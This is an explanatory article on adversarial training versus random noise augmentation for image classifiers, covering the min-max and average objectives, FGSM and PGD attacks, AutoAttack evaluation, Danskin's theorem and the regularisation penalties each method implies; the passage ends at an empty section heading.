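# Adversarial training compared with random data augmentation: the worst perturbation or the average one

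## The three training objectives

Adversarial training and random data augmentation are meant to make a machine-learning model robust, so that small changes to an input don't change its answer. Both train the model on altered copies of its training examples. Random augmentation applies a randomly chosen alteration, such as a little noise on every pixel of a photograph. Adversarial training uses an algorithm to search, within a fixed limit, for the alteration that most harms the current model's performance. Researchers developed both methods largely on image classifiers, for which the definitions are easiest to state.

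A classifier is a function with adjustable parameters θ (in a neural network, its weights). It takes an input x, such as an image, and returns a probability for each possible label. Its prediction is the label with the highest probability. A loss function measures how badly those probabilities fit the correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gave to y. The loss is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 4.6 when p is 0.01.

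Write ℓ(x, y) for the loss of the current model on one example. Ordinary training adjusts θ to make the average loss small. Ideally this would be the average over every example the world might supply, written E[ℓ(x, y)]. Nobody has access to that distribution, so in practice training minimises the average over a finite training set, a procedure known as empirical risk minimisation. Let δ stand for a change to the input. The three objectives are then:

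- Standard training: minimise over θ the quantity E[ ℓ(x, y) ]
- Noise training: minimise over θ the quantity E[ E over δ ∼ P of ℓ(x + δ, y) ]
- Adversarial training: minimise over θ the quantity E[ max over δ ∈ Δ of ℓ(x + δ, y) ]

P is the distribution of random perturbations, and Δ is the set of all allowed perturbations. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) sets out the three objectives side by side in nearly this form. All three have the same outer average over examples and the same label y, which stays fixed when the input is perturbed. Noise training and adversarial training differ only in the inner problem, where noise training takes an average over perturbations and adversarial training takes a maximum.

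Standard training minimizes the loss on the training examples only, not on the points around them. Noise training minimizes the average loss over random changes to each example, so a model can do badly on a few changes if it does well on the rest. Adversarial training minimizes the largest loss over all allowed changes. Suppose an image has a thousand allowed changes, all equally likely, and the model's loss is 0.01 on 999 of them and 5 on the last. The average loss is about 0.015 and the maximum is 5, so noise training has almost nothing left to correct on this image, while adversarial training still has a large loss to reduce.

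The maximum loss can never be smaller than the average, provided P only produces changes that lie in Δ. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) therefore describes adversarial training as minimising an upper bound on the expected loss under noise. A low maximum loss also guarantees that no allowed change fools the model on that example, which a low average does not. *Robustness between the worst and average case* (Rice, Bair and colleagues, 2021) reports the standard complaints that the worst-case objective puts too much weight on the worst case and that the average-case objective is "not robust enough". Several later objectives sit between the two.

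### What counts as a small change

The perturbation set should contain only changes that preserve the correct label. For example, a picture of a cat with slightly altered pixels is still a picture of a cat. Researchers usually enforce this by limiting the size of δ to at most ε, and they commonly measure size in one of two ways.

The ℓ∞ norm of a change is its largest single entry, ignoring sign. Under an ℓ∞ limit, no entry may exceed ε in size, so Δ is a box around the input. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. The standard example, ε = 8/255, therefore lets every red, green and blue value of every pixel change at once, each by up to eight of the original steps in either direction. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, uses this limit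 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, and 4/255 for the larger images of ImageNet.

The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and an ℓ2 limit makes Δ a ball. RobustBench uses a limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). A change of length 0.5 moves each value by about 2.3 steps if it is spread evenly, but if it is concentrated on one value, it moves that value by 127 steps, which exceeds the ℓ∞ limit. A change that moves every value by the full ℓ∞ limit has a length of about 1.74, which exceeds the ℓ2 limit. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so anyone claiming robustness has to state which set they mean.

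These limits are conventions, and some researchers dispute them. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that attacks at 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors catch nearly all the resulting images, and that results on low-resolution images do not generalize to higher-resolution ones. Croce and colleagues themselves call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient. Accuracy at 8/255 is best used to compare training methods under the same limit, since it is a poor measure of how safe a deployed system would be.

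Noise training takes an average, so it needs a probability for each change as well as a set of changes. A common choice is uniform noise, which draws each entry independently between −ε and ε and so stays inside the ℓ∞ box. Another is Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve and has no upper limit, so the two objectives no longer cover the same changes. As Rice and colleagues point out, a maximum over everything a Gaussian can produce is meaningless, because the worst change may lie arbitrarily far from the original input. Anyone comparing Gaussian noise training with adversarial training therefore has to choose the spread of the noise and the limit ε separately, and the result can depend on both choices.

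### Searching for the worst change

An average is easy to estimate: draw a few changes and take the mean of their losses. A maximum requires a search, and the usual guide is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a list of numbers giving how fast the loss rises as each input value rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, keeps only the signs of those numbers and moves every input value by the full allowance:

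δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(x, y))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs only one gradient computation. For a linear classifier such as logistic regression, it finds the exact maximum of the loss over the ℓ∞ box. For a deep network, whose gradient can change direction as the input moves, it only approximates that maximum, but the perturbation it finds often still causes errors. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9%.

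Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(xᵗ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, returns any point that has left the perturbation set to the nearest point inside it. For the ℓ∞ box, the projection simply clips each entry of the change at ±ε. (The word "descent" is a convention; as an attack, the procedure climbs the loss.) When they trained on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues started from a random point in the box and took seven steps of size 2 with a limit of 8, in units of 1/255. Seven such steps could carry a pixel value a distance of 14, so the projection does real work.

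Neither method is guaranteed to find the true maximum, because the loss surface of a deep network has many local maxima. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The maxima it found were far apart but had similar loss values, with no outliers. This is good evidence that PGD gets close to the highest loss a gradient-based search will find, though they acknowledged that a higher, isolated maximum could still exist. In practice, adversarial training therefore minimises the largest loss the search finds, which may be lower than the true maximum.

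### Clean, noise and adversarial accuracy

Each of the three objectives has a corresponding measure. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Noise accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after a random change to each input, and adversarial accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a specified attack. If 99% of random changes to an image are harmless, that image contributes 0.99 to the expected number of correct classifications under noise, but it contributes nothing to adversarial accuracy when the attack finds one of the harmful changes.

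A related term is probabilistic robustness, the probability that a prediction stays correct under a random change. Some papers compute it only over inputs that the model classifies correctly when they are clean. A model with 80% clean accuracy might then score 99%, while its noise accuracy would be around 80%.

Clean and noise accuracy are simple to measure, but an estimate of adversarial accuracy is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact figure is intractable in general, and NP-hard for the norm limits above even when the network has a single layer. An attack gives an upper bound, because each success proves that the model fails on that input, while an input that survives may still fail under a stronger attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3% and an adversarial accuracy of 56.1% under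 FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. RobustBench lists their model with a clean accuracy of 87.14% and an adversarial accuracy of 44.04% under AutoAttack, a stronger battery of attacks.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack because PGD on its own had made many models look more robust than they were. They attributed this partly to PGD's fixed step size and partly to the cross-entropy loss. When a model gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, leaving PGD no gradient to follow. When they divided one such model's raw scores by a constant, which doesn't change its predictions, the attack began to work.

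AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One maximizes the cross-entropy, and the other maximizes a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's scores. A third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so a model cannot defeat it by having uninformative gradients. The user has no attack settings to tune, so poor tuning cannot weaken the test. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers and obtained a lower accuracy than the published one in all but two cases. For 13 models, the drop exceeded 10%. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

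### How the objectives developed

Noise training is the oldest of the robust objectives. Robey and colleagues trace it to a 1992 paper by Lasse Holmström and Petri Koistinen, which had circulated as a research report in 1990. In *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training With Noise*, Koistinen and Holmström (1991) pick a training example at random, draw a noise vector, add a scaled version of it to x and keep y. They wanted to stop networks from overfitting small datasets, not to defend against an attacker. On an artificial two-class problem with 44 original training examples, noise cut the average error rate from 28.1% to 18.9%; the best possible classifier would have reached 11.6%. They also cautioned against choosing the amount of noise blindly.

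In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that accurate image networks fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed by a tiny amount to cause errors. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), they observed that random sampling near an image was an inefficient way to find such inputs, and used a numerical optimiser instead. Many of the examples also caused errors in networks with other architectures or training data.

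Training on these examples helped somewhat, but the optimiser was too slow for regular use in training. FGSM, introduced a year later, was fast enough. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on an equal mixture of the clean loss and the loss at the FGSM point, and its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

In *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015), Huang, Xu and colleagues dropped the clean half of the mixture and stated the training problem, for general losses and norms, as minimizing the highest loss that any allowed change could cause. They solved the inner maximization with a linear approximation, which under an ℓ∞ limit gives the FGSM step again. Mądry and colleagues kept this min-max form, which they traced to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s, but replaced the single step with PGD. At larger values of ε, the networks they trained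 on FGSM examples overfitted to the narrow range of changes that FGSM produces and showed no robustness against PGD.

Searching for the worst perturbation with seven steps of PGD adds seven gradient computations to every training batch, whereas drawing a random perturbation adds almost no computation. Adversarial training also tends to lower clean accuracy. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 trained models on seven datasets. In most cases, adversarial training improved resistance to random changes as well as to attacks, while methods aimed at random changes kept more clean accuracy but were less resistant to attacks. Random draws would be preferable if they gave the same protection, so the question is when training on the average perturbation can adequately replace training on the worst one.

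## How adversarial training works as data augmentation

As programs, noise training and adversarial training are almost identical. One weight update in each goes as follows:

| Step | Noise training | Adversarial training with PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take a batch of examples (x, y) | Take a batch of examples (x, y) |
| 2 | Draw one random change δ for each x | Start from a random δ for each x and take K steps that raise the current model's loss, returning to the perturbation set after each step |
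| 3 | Pair x + δ with the old label y | Pair x + δ with the old label y |
| 4 | Compute the loss on x + δ | Compute the loss on x + δ |
| 5 | Update the weights to reduce that loss | Update the weights to reduce that loss |

Only step 2 differs. Huang and colleagues call the altered input with its original label a "pseudo-sample". Their algorithm updates the network on pseudo-samples exactly as it would on ordinary examples, so nothing in the weight update is specific to robustness.

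Step 2 also accounts for the difference in computation. A forward pass runs an input through the network to get the loss, and a backward pass works back through the layers to get gradients. Noise training, like standard training, needs one of each per batch. PGD needs one of each for every one of its K search steps, plus one more for the weight update, for a total of K + 1. With K = 10, each batch takes 11 forward and 11 backward passes, or roughly eleven times the computation.

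The seven-step search that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 therefore takes 8 forward and 8 backward passes, and their 40-step search on MNIST takes 41 of each. They ran only one search each time an image appeared in a batch, because the image would get a new random starting point the next time. In *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2023) attribute the slowness of adversarial training to the need to keep constructing adversarial examples for the entire training set.

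### Why an ordinary weight update works

In noise training, the random changes come from a distribution that does not depend on the weights, so the gradient of the average loss is the average of the gradients. A single random draw therefore gives an unbiased estimate of that gradient.

Adversarial training needs more of an argument. Let φ(θ) be the largest loss on one example over the perturbation set, and let δ* be the perturbation that produces it. When the weights θ change, the loss at δ* changes, but δ* may change too, because a different perturbation may produce the largest loss for the new model. Step 5 treats δ* as a constant.

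Danskin's theorem, a 1967 result in optimisation theory, gives conditions under which this is harmless. The perturbation set must be closed and bounded (strictly, compact). For every δ the loss must be differentiable in the weights, and its gradient must vary continuously with both the weights and δ. If exactly one change attains the maximum, then

∇φ(θ) = ∇θ ℓ(x + δ*, y), with δ* held fixed.

The toy loss g(θ, δ) = θδ − δ²/2 shows why the worst perturbation δ* can be held fixed when differentiating with respect to the weights θ. For any θ, g is largest at δ* = θ, where it equals θ²/2, so the slope of this maximum at θ = 3 is 3. Holding δ at 3 and differentiating g with respect to θ also gives 3. The slopes agree because g is flat in δ at its peak, so the slight movement of δ* when θ changes has no first-order effect on g. If δ* is in a corner of the ℓ∞ box, the loss is usually not flat there,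 but then a slight change in the weights leaves δ* in the same corner.

Goodfellow and colleagues wondered whether training should account for how the attack changes with the network's weights. Gradient descent cannot do this with FGSM, because the derivative of its sign function is either zero or undefined. They therefore tried differentiable attacks, such as small rotations of the input, and let the gradient pass through them. These attacks regularised the network much less, perhaps because they produced easier examples. Danskin's theorem gives another reason to expect little benefit from differentiating through the attack. If the attack finds the exact perturbation that maximises the loss, and that perturbation is unique, the way it changes with the weights contributes nothing to the gradient.

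Deep networks meet the theorem's conditions only roughly. Many use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so the loss has kinks where its gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues argue that the set of kinks has measure zero and that training will in practice never land on one. Huang and colleagues had already proved a version of the result that holds "almost everywhere", which allows for such exceptions.

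PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, and this problem is harder to dismiss. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states that for this reason Danskin's theorem "does not strictly apply" to adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the global maximum of some smaller region around it, so the update still lowers the loss at that adversarial example. This is a weaker claim, because the largest loss over the whole perturbation set may not fall. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in which the search stops at a point that is stationary but not optimal. The gradient with respect to the weights is zero there, so training stalls even though the true maximum lies elsewhere.

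The argument also weakens when several perturbations tie for the largest loss. If the weights move in a direction h, φ then changes at the largest of the rates h · ∇θ ℓ(x + δ, y) among the tied perturbations δ. Mądry and colleagues concluded that a step against the gradient at any one of these perturbations would lower φ. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which such a step can raise the robust loss whatever the learning rate.

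An invented example with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose changes A and B tie for the highest loss, and their loss gradients are (1, 2) and (1, −2). A step in the direction −(1, 2) lowers the loss at A at a rate of 5 but raises the loss at B at a rate of 3, so the maximum goes up. A step in the direction (−1, 0) lowers both. Latorre and colleagues propose a method that looks for directions like this. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the method computes several adversarial examples for each input and finds the best combination of their gradients.

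When several perturbations tie for the highest loss, the subgradient method still approaches the minimum if the loss is convex in the parameters and the steps shrink suitably. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states a version of Danskin's theorem for the convex case, in which the gradient at any one maximiser is a valid subgradient of φ. A subgradient step can still raise the objective temporarily. The loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights, so this convergence guarantee does not apply.

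Exact ties may be rare at arbitrary weights, but training tends to create them, because it lowers the loss at the worst change until some other change is equally bad. Mądry and colleagues found many widely separated maxima with similar losses, which suggests that near-ties are common. The ordinary update still seems to work, since the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily when Mądry and colleagues trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Latorre and colleagues acknowledge that PGD training still performs better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation (a layer that rescales the network's internal values), and that current theory can't explain why. Support for the ordinary update in deep networks therefore comes more from experiments than from Danskin's theorem.

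### Adversarial examples go out of date

Danskin's theorem applies to the gradient at the weights used to find δ*. Updating those weights may change the worst perturbation, so Goodfellow and colleagues continually regenerated their adversarial examples to make them "resist the current version of the model". Random noise doesn't depend on the weights, so an engineer could save a thousand noisy copies of every image before training and use them throughout.

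In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, an attack's success depended heavily on which model it was computed against. Their adversarially trained network correctly classified 86.0% of seven-step PGD images computed against a copy of the network that had received only standard training, compared with 50.0% of those computed against itself. Huang and colleagues ran a similar test on CIFAR-10 under an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Their network scored 83.1% on a fixed set of adversarial images built against a standard network and 76.0% on images built against itself. Both comparisons concern testing, but they show why a low loss on stored attacks is weak evidence of a low loss on fresh ones.

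Training on a stored set has a further problem, which is easiest to see in a linear classifier that predicts the sign of w · x, with labels y of +1 and −1. Its worst change under an ℓ∞ limit is

δ = −y · ε · sign(w).

The attack subtracts the same pattern from every example of one class and adds it to every example of the other, so the perturbation carries information about the label. If the perturbed examples stay fixed while the weights change, the model can lower its loss by learning to recognise the old attack.

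In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) treat training as a game between an attacker and a trainer who take turns. The attacker computes the worst change to the inputs for the current weights. The trainer then finds the best weights for those altered inputs, and the attacker moves again. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y w · x), plus a penalty on large weights. Each feature (input value) has mean μ in class +1 and −μ in class −1, and the features are independent given the label. A feature is non-robust if the size of μ is at most ε, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse its average relation to the label.

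If μ = 0.01, ε = 0.02 and the feature's weight is positive, the attacker subtracts 0.02 from the feature in class +1, which moves its mean to −0.01. A low value now indicates class +1, so the trainer makes the weight negative. The attacker then adds 0.02 instead, the mean becomes 0.03, and the trainer makes the weight positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weight of a non-robust feature never keeps the same sign from one round to the next. They also prove that the weights never converge if there are enough non-robust features, ε is more than twice their means, and the penalty on large weights is strong enough.

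Balcan and colleagues also minimised the min-max objective directly, by substituting the formula for the worst perturbation into the loss so that the perturbation changes with the weights. They prove that the solution gives every non-robust feature a weight of zero, so the objective itself does not cause the problem.

They compared alternating training with direct minimisation on artificial data with one robust feature, which matched the label 70% of the time, and about 2,000 non-robust features with the means and limit used above. Alternating training reached 100% clean accuracy and 0% adversarial accuracy. Direct minimisation reached 70% on both, the highest accuracy possible using only the robust feature. On MNIST images of 0 and 1, with ε = 64/255 and five weight updates per attack, adversarial accuracy after ten rounds was about 80% for direct minimisation and 20% for alternating training.

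Balcan and colleagues then varied the number of weight updates between attacks, and so how stale the adversarial examples became. With one update per attack, the two procedures gave similar adversarial accuracy. One extra update cut the accuracy of alternating training by 10%, and two extra updates cut it by almost 20%. Danskin's theorem predicts the similar accuracy at one update, though Balcan and colleagues found it surprising. A small change in the weights does not alter sign(w) unless some weight crosses zero, so for a single step it makes no difference whether the attack moves with the weights or stays fixed.

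Ordinary PGD training computes a new attack for every update, so the collapse in the linear game mainly shows the risk of reusing old attacks. The proof also assumes independent features, but Xu, Li and colleagues object in *AT-Field*, a 2026 conference paper, that features in deep classifiers depend on one another. They suspect a different obstacle to convergence. When examples of different classes lie close together in the network's internal representation, an update that lowers the loss on one batch can raise it on another. They argue that this happens more often in adversarial training because attacks push examples towards other classes. Their derivation relies on linear approximations of the loss, so it makes this mechanism plausible but doesn't show how much of the difficulty the mechanism explains.

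### Unnatural inputs with copied labels

Augmentation usually applies changes that the designer expects in the test set, such as a small shift of the image. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that adversarial training uses inputs that are unlikely to occur naturally but expose flaws in the model. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3% on Mądry and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 network, whereas more realistic training images would normally raise it. Mądry and colleagues also used random crops and flips, which shows that the two kinds of alteration can serve different purposes in the same training run.

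The copied label is correct only if the change preserves the true class, and adversarial training depends on this more than noise training does. If one random change in a thousand makes a 3 look like an 8, noise training rarely draws it, and the wrong label has little effect on the average. An adversarial search looks for changes that give a high loss under the old label, and a good classifier will have a high loss on an image that now shows an 8 but is still labelled 3. The search therefore tends to find changes that should not have been in the perturbation set, and the update then penalises the model for a correct answer.

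If an attack can change every pixel by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, it can turn any image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can recover the label. Mądry and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing its models only with FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues defend their limit of 0.25 on MNIST by noting that the pixels are nearly all black or white, so people can still read the altered digits. Limits in another norm need a separate check. Mądry and colleagues show MNIST digits with ℓ2 changes of length up to 4, and judge that some are altered enough to mislead people too.

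Goodfellow and colleagues also compare adversarial training to active learning, in which a model selects unlabelled examples and a person labels them. In adversarial training, the attack selects the new point, and a rule, rather than a person, gives it the label of the nearby original. The weakness is that the rule keeps the old label even when the perturbation has turned a 3 into an 8, which a person could notice. The perturbation set therefore has to be chosen to exclude such cases.

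### Mixing clean and adversarial examples

Augmented datasets often keep the original examples alongside the altered ones. The equal mixture of clean and FGSM loss that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on is one setting of a more general formula:

α · ℓ(x, y) + (1 − α) · ℓ(x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(x, y)), y)

Setting α = 1 gives standard training, and α = 0 trains only on the FGSM points. They used an equal mixture, α = 0.5, and did not tune it because this first guess worked well enough. On MNIST the mixture improved accuracy on clean images as well as on attacks. The error rate of their original network fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network had an error rate of 1.14% without adversarial training and averaged 0.78% over five runs with it. In this experiment adversarial examples reduced overfitting, as augmentation normally does. The CIFAR-10 figures from Mądry and colleagues, who trained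 without the clean half, show that the benefit does not extend to every dataset and form of the method.

Because the mixture combines clean and adversarial loss, a low value does not guarantee low adversarial loss. The clean term pulls the weights towards accuracy on unmodified inputs even when that makes the model easier to attack. Xu and colleagues give the clean term a weight of only 0.1. For each adversarial example, their method finds the clean training example that the network represents most similarly and puts the two in the same update. Compared with the method they built on, this slightly raised both clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 82.25% to 83.07%, and accuracy under AutoAttack, from 48.33% to 48.58%.

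Goodfellow and colleagues also interpret adversarial training as hard-example mining among noisy inputs, which means choosing the examples on which the model does worst from a pool of possible training examples. The pool here is every point that uniform noise within ±ε could produce. Most of these points add little to training, because the effects of random changes to many pixels largely cancel out, and some points even lower the loss. The attack concentrates training on the points where the model does badly.

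The comparison with hard-example mining explains why adversarial examples can be more useful per update than random ones, but mining selects from examples that already exist. PGD uses the model's gradient to construct a point that a practical number of random draws might never include. Mining also leaves the pool of examples unchanged, so a difficult example it selects is still part of the data distribution. An adversarial point may matter only for the attack, and may no longer be useful even for that after the model's next update.

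Adversarial training uses the same procedure as data augmentation, but its objective is different. A programmer can turn a noise-training loop into an adversarial one by replacing a single function, as long as that function has access to the current model. Noise training minimizes the average loss over a larger but fixed distribution of inputs that doesn't depend on the model. Adversarial training tries to lower the largest loss over the whole perturbation set, and each weight update changes which inputs come next. Someone who treats it as ordinary data augmentation might generate the adversarial examples once, train until the model fits them, and report the result as robustness.

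A fixed dataset could in principle work even in the linear game. Balcan and colleagues show that the game has an equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side can improve on alone. At this equilibrium, the attacker shifts each non-robust feature by exactly its class mean, so that the feature no longer indicates the label on average. A trainer who applied those shifts once and then trained normally would get the robust classifier. But building that dataset requires knowing which features are non-robust and what their means are. The worst-case attack does not produce the same shifts, because it pushes the non-robust features past zero instead of stopping there.

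## How replacing the maximum with an average changes the objective

For small changes to the input, a Taylor expansion shows how the choice between an average and a maximum affects the loss. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and H for the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives. For a small change δ,

ℓ(x + δ, y) ≈ ℓ(x, y) + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The middle term is proportional to the size of the change and the last term to its square, so the middle term dominates for small changes unless something cancels it.

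Under an ℓ∞ limit, the FGSM step makes g · δ as large as possible. Its value is then ε times the sum of the absolute entries of g, which is the ℓ1 norm ‖g‖₁:

max over δ of ℓ(x + δ, y) ≈ ℓ(x, y) + ε‖g‖₁

Now let each entry of δ be an independent uniform draw between −ε and ε. Each entry has mean zero, so g · δ averages to zero. The products of different entries also average to zero, and the square of each entry averages ε²/3. Only the diagonal of the Hessian survives, and the sum of that diagonal is its trace, tr(H):

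average over δ of ℓ(x + δ, y) ≈ ℓ(x, y) + (ε²/6) · tr(H)

Halving ε therefore halves the increase from the worst change but divides the increase from noise by four. The average can fall below the clean loss if the trace is negative, but the maximum cannot, because δ = 0 is always allowed. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) describe how the effects of the coordinates add up under an attack but cancel statistically under random noise. The same argument works for other limits on δ, such as an ℓ2 limit, under which the increase from the worst change is ε‖g‖₂.

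### Ten thousand weak features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial task that makes the size of the difference easy to compute. The task also has one reliable feature, which is left out for now. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has 10,000 weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.03y and variance 1. A single weak feature predicts the label correctly only 51.2% of the time.

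One linear classifier gives every feature a weight of 0.01 and predicts the sign of w · x. Its margin, y(w · x), is positive when the prediction is correct. The margin has a mean of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3 and a variance of 10,000 × 0.01² = 1, so clean accuracy is 99.87%.

Uniform noise with ε = 0.06 adds a variance of 0.06²/3 = 0.0012 to each feature and, with these weights, the same amount to the margin. This added noise has a standard deviation of 0.035, which raises the margin's total standard deviation from 1 to 1.0006 and lowers accuracy by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

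The worst change within the same limit subtracts 0.06y from every feature, shifting each by 6% of its standard deviation. This lowers the margin by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.06 = 6, so the mean margin becomes −3 and accuracy falls to 0.13%.

### Two kinds of penalty

Both expansions are the ordinary loss plus a penalty, so each training method should act roughly like standard training with an extra term. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) derives this term for noise. Let f(x) be a network's output, t the target and ½(f(x) − t)² the loss, and let the noise have variance η² in each coordinate (ε²/3 for the uniform noise above). The trace of the Hessian then has two parts. The first is the sum of the squared slopes of the output, (∂f/∂xᵢ)². The second is the error f(x) − t multiplied by the sum of the output's second derivatives, ∂²f/∂xᵢ². This second part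 has no lower bound, so it is unsuitable as a training penalty.

Bishop showed that the awkward part drops out at the minimum. The network that minimises the noisy objective has an output close to the average target for each input, within a distance of order η². The errors then average out, and the second-derivative part contributes only at a higher order. What remains is

½η² Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

averaged over the data. This is a Tikhonov regulariser, a standard penalty that favours smooth functions. The two penalties differ at most weights but lead to the same minimum. The argument needs small noise, plenty of data and a network flexible enough to match the average targets. For cross-entropy with a single output probability p, the same steps give squared slopes of p divided by p(1 − p).

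Training on the worst change instead adds a penalty on the slope of the loss, without squaring it. *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss* (Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi, 2018) shows that training on one-step attacks equals standard training plus ε‖g‖₁ for ℓ∞ attacks, or ε‖g‖₂ for ℓ2 attacks, up to terms of order ε². The penalty has half the weight if half the training loss comes from clean inputs, as in the mixture that Goodfellow and colleagues used. In Finlay and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the largest ℓ2 gradient norm on the test images fell from 85.2 for an undefended network to 35.8 after FGSM training and 32.1 after training on one-step ℓ2 attacks.

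Linear regression shows the contrast without any approximation. Suppose the prediction is β · x, the residual is r = t − β · x, and the loss is r². Uniform noise in the ℓ∞ box makes the average loss exactly

r² + (ε²/3)‖β‖₂²

which is the objective of ridge regression, a common method that penalises the sum of squared weights. The largest loss over the same box is

(|r| + ε‖β‖₁)²

as Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, show for norms in general. This objective resembles the lasso, which penalises the sum of absolute weights and tends to set many weights to zero. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, Ribeiro and colleagues found that ℓ∞ adversarial training and the lasso gave almost indistinguishable coefficients as the strength of each method varied.

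The same box of allowed changes produces an ℓ2 penalty under the average and an ℓ1 penalty under the maximum. A classifier with 10,000 weights of 0.01 has an ℓ2 norm of 1 and an ℓ1 norm of 100, while a classifier with a single weight of 1 has a norm of 1 by both measures. The ℓ2 penalty is therefore the same for both classifiers, but the ℓ1 penalty is much smaller for the one with a single weight.

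### The exact form for logistic regression

Logistic regression also has an exact adversarial objective, which Goodfellow and colleagues derived. With margin m = y(w · x + b), the ordinary loss is log(1 + exp(−m)). The worst change in the ℓ∞ box lowers the margin of every example by ε‖w‖₁, so the largest loss is

log(1 + exp(−(m − ε‖w‖₁)))

(In the published formula the label also multiplies the ε‖w‖₁ term, which gives the wrong sign for class −1.)

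An ordinary L1 penalty minimises log(1 + exp(−m)) + λ‖w‖₁ instead. The adversarial objective has the same norm inside the loss, where a large margin can cancel its effect. As ‖w‖₁ grows at a fixed clean margin, the adversarial loss rises at a rate of ε times the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label after the attack. If the attack lowers the margin from 3 to −3, that rate is 0.95ε. If it lowers the margin from 12 to 6, the rate is only 0.0025ε. The ordinary L1 penalty rises at the rate λ in both cases.

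Goodfellow and colleagues regard L1 weight decay as more pessimistic than adversarial training because it keeps penalising weights on examples that the model already classifies with a comfortable margin. On MNIST, they trained networks successfully on attacks with ε = 0.25, but an L1 coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the training error above 5%. When a model fits its data poorly, however, few of its margins are large enough to switch off the penalty from adversarial training, which then makes the underfitting worse.

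L1 penalties can still make a linear model more robust. In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) revisited a logistic regression experiment in which Goodfellow and colleagues had separated MNIST 3s from 7s. The original model had 1.6% error on clean images and 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25. Strong weight decay raised the clean error to about 4% but cut the FGSM error to 64% with an L2 penalty and 43% with an L1 penalty, which the formula suggests should do better against this attack. Galloway and colleagues nonetheless preferred the L2 penalty and warned against judging a model by one attack at one strength.

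### Where the expansions fail

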